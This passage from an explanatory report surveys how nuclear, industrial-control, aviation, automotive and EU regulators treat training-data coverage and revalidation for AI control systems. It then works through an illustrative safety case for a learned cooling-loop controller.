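The participants organised their arguments around three claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them initially, and that it will continue to meet them. The third claim is hard to support for a learned system. Adelard expects almost any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation, since even the order of the data can change the model. ONR's report is more lenient about changes in general and says operators should have a proportionate way to decide how much to recheck. Retraining the cooling loop's controller could change its response to every condition, so the engineers should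 repeat all the tests. Replacing a thermometer with an identical one might need only a calibration check.

ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommends assuming that the existing training data are no longer adequate when an AI system moves to a new operation or phase. For example, an operator who moved a system from one cooling loop to another could not simply reuse the first loop's evidence, even if the two loops looked alike.

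An operator may also buy its controller from a supplier that treats the training data as a trade secret. The operator remains legally accountable, so it should secure access to the evidence about coverage before signing the contract.

### The Canadian, UK and US regulators

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) is a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to its disclaimer, it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance.

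The paper advises anyone considering a new use for a model to understand the "bounding conditions" of its training. For example, a model trained to inspect one type of metal weld may not work on another. For the cooling loop, the bounding conditions would include the recorded heat loads, flows and river temperatures. Developers should also report how the inputs varied, since ranges alone do not show whether the pump's effect can be determined from the log.

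The regulators warn that a deployed model may receive data that its training data did not represent, and suggest continuous automated monitoring. They consider testing alone unable to provide significant assurance of safety for most AI systems, and say that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail.

The paper sorts uses of AI by the consequences of failure and the degree of autonomy. AI control algorithms can fall into the most demanding group, where failure could be serious and people may not have time to check each output. In this group, either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to contain its failures. Containing failures is usually more practical because nobody can quantify the AI's reliability.

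In November 2026, the NRC still presented this paper as the product of its collaboration with Canada and the UK, and mentioned no successor. A newer project with France and Germany is about language processing, such as classifying event reports. In October 2024, after reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, the NRC concluded that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. A working group was still discussing possible guidance in September 2025, according to Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. Later documents may use the term "super intelligence", which the agency now uses for AI following an executive order of September 2026, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page.

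All three regulators also supported RegLab, an international exercise on AI that looks for anomalies in live nuclear plant data. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says participants wanted data sets that were representative and well governed, not just large. They also concluded that an AI system's ability to explain its outputs is not enough where safety is at stake. The report recommends developing standards for verifying AI, so regulators and developers had not yet settled how to judge coverage.

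### Advice for industrial control systems

Nine security agencies from seven countries published the voluntary guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) on December 3, 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, so the guidance applies to power grids and waterworks as well as cooling loops.

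The agencies acknowledge that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture and say that developers need operators' expertise to assemble good data. They do not suggest a way to measure coverage, but they are more specific about testing. They say developers should test first on infrastructure built for tests, then on more realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then in production. For the cooling loop, the middle stage could connect the real control hardware to a simulated loop. Engineers could then test how the hardware responds to a pump trip at full load without overheating any equipment.

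The agencies also ask for failsafes that return the plant to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to switch. They say operators should cover the AI's possible failures in their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. They advise limiting active control by AI without a person involved. A cooling controller that adjusts the pump every few seconds cannot wait for approval of each adjustment, but a person could approve any change to its limits.

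### Aviation, road vehicles and the EU AI Act

Aviation guidance is more specific about coverage. EASA asks developers to give the range and distribution of each parameter of the domain, and an assessor can compare the data with these. But EASA's paper is guidance, and its extension to reinforcement learning is only a proposal.

Adelard lists ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on safety and AI, among the current international standards for road vehicles. ISO can publish a PAS (publicly available specification) without the full process for an international standard. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should address and doesn't set a required performance score. Neither is itself a law, but a regulator or customer can ask a developer to follow them.

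The EU AI Act (2024) is binding, but its main data requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them. Article 9 requires developers to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life.

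These requirements resemble Adelard's principles and also leave open how much data is enough. A developer who over-represents pump trips would have to explain why the system's purpose justifies data that do not match normal service.

A cooling controller could count as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity or heating. Cars and aircraft are largely outside these articles because they have their own EU safety laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start date for many of the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Developers should therefore take the dates from the latest amended text.

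### A coverage claim for the cooling loop

Suppose the operator claims that if the pump trips at any heat load from 10% to 110% of normal, the coolant will stay less than 15 degrees above its set point, and the loop's hot and cold sides will stay less than 25 degrees apart. The table gives an illustrative case.

| Condition | Evidence | Gap | Measure that covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip in steady running | One recorded trip at full load, 60 staged trips at 5% or 10% load, and 2,000 simulated trips at 10% to 110% | Only one measured trip above 10% load | A fixed rule cuts the heat load to 30% when the rotor slows |
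| Trip during start-up | Simulated trips | No measurements | The heat load stays at or below 30% until the pump has run steadily for an hour |
| Trip while the thermometer reads low | Staged trips with false readings | No data on slow drift | The rule uses the rotor sensor, and a second thermometer checks the first |
| Seized pump | None | The flow stops faster and may meet more resistance | The heat source shuts off if the two sides are 20 degrees apart |

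The operator relies mainly on the fixed rule, so it has to justify that rule separately from the learned controller. The earlier formula for natural circulation predicts a difference of about 17 degrees at 30% load, based on the 8 degrees measured at 10%. If friction is proportional to the flow instead of to its square, the difference should be about 14 degrees. Both values are below 25 degrees.

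The rule should also finish cutting the heat load within the pump's 30-second coast-down. This is because the first formula gives a difference of about 40 degrees between the two sides under natural circulation at 110% load, even though the coolant warms by only 1.1 degrees per minute at that load and would take more than 13 minutes to reach the 15-degree limit.

Suppose the rule worked in all 60 staged trips. By the rule of three, it could still fail in up to 5% of similar trips. One trip in ten years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.47 trips a year, at 95% confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives

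0.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.024

or about one missed trip every 42 years. The confidence that both limits hold is at least 90%, not 95%. The separate shut-offs at 15 and 20 degrees would provide further protection.

A regulator could still reject this case because the staged trips may not resemble real ones. The engineers stopped the pump with a switch, but a power failure could also stop it. That failure might also disable the rotor sensor or the equipment that cuts the heat load, and none of the 60 tests covered this. The operator could respond by staging trips by cutting the power supply, with a heat source that turns off when it loses power.

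The regulator could also object that the evidence above 10% load comes almost entirely from simulations, and that the operators restarted the pump ten minutes into the only recorded trip, perhaps before the loop had settled. Staging a few trips at 20% and 30% load could narrow this gap. The operator would still have no measurements of the rule cutting the heat load from full power, only tests of the control hardware on a simulated loop.

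Evidence that was adequate at first can become outdated. Deposits in the pipes could gradually increase the flow resistance, so the regulator might ask the operator to repeat the test at 10% load every year. A rise in the temperature difference from 8 to 10 degrees would mean that the resistance had roughly doubled. The predicted difference at 30% load would then be about 21 degrees, and the heat source would shut off instead of continuing at reduced load.

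Finally, the regulator could ask why the loop needs a learned controller at all. CNSC, ONR and NRC say that technology should be as simple as possible for its purpose, and ONR wants risk assessments to compare AI with the alternatives. If a conventional controller would hold the temperature almost as well, the operator may be unable to justify the added uncertainty of a learned one, no matter how good its training data is.
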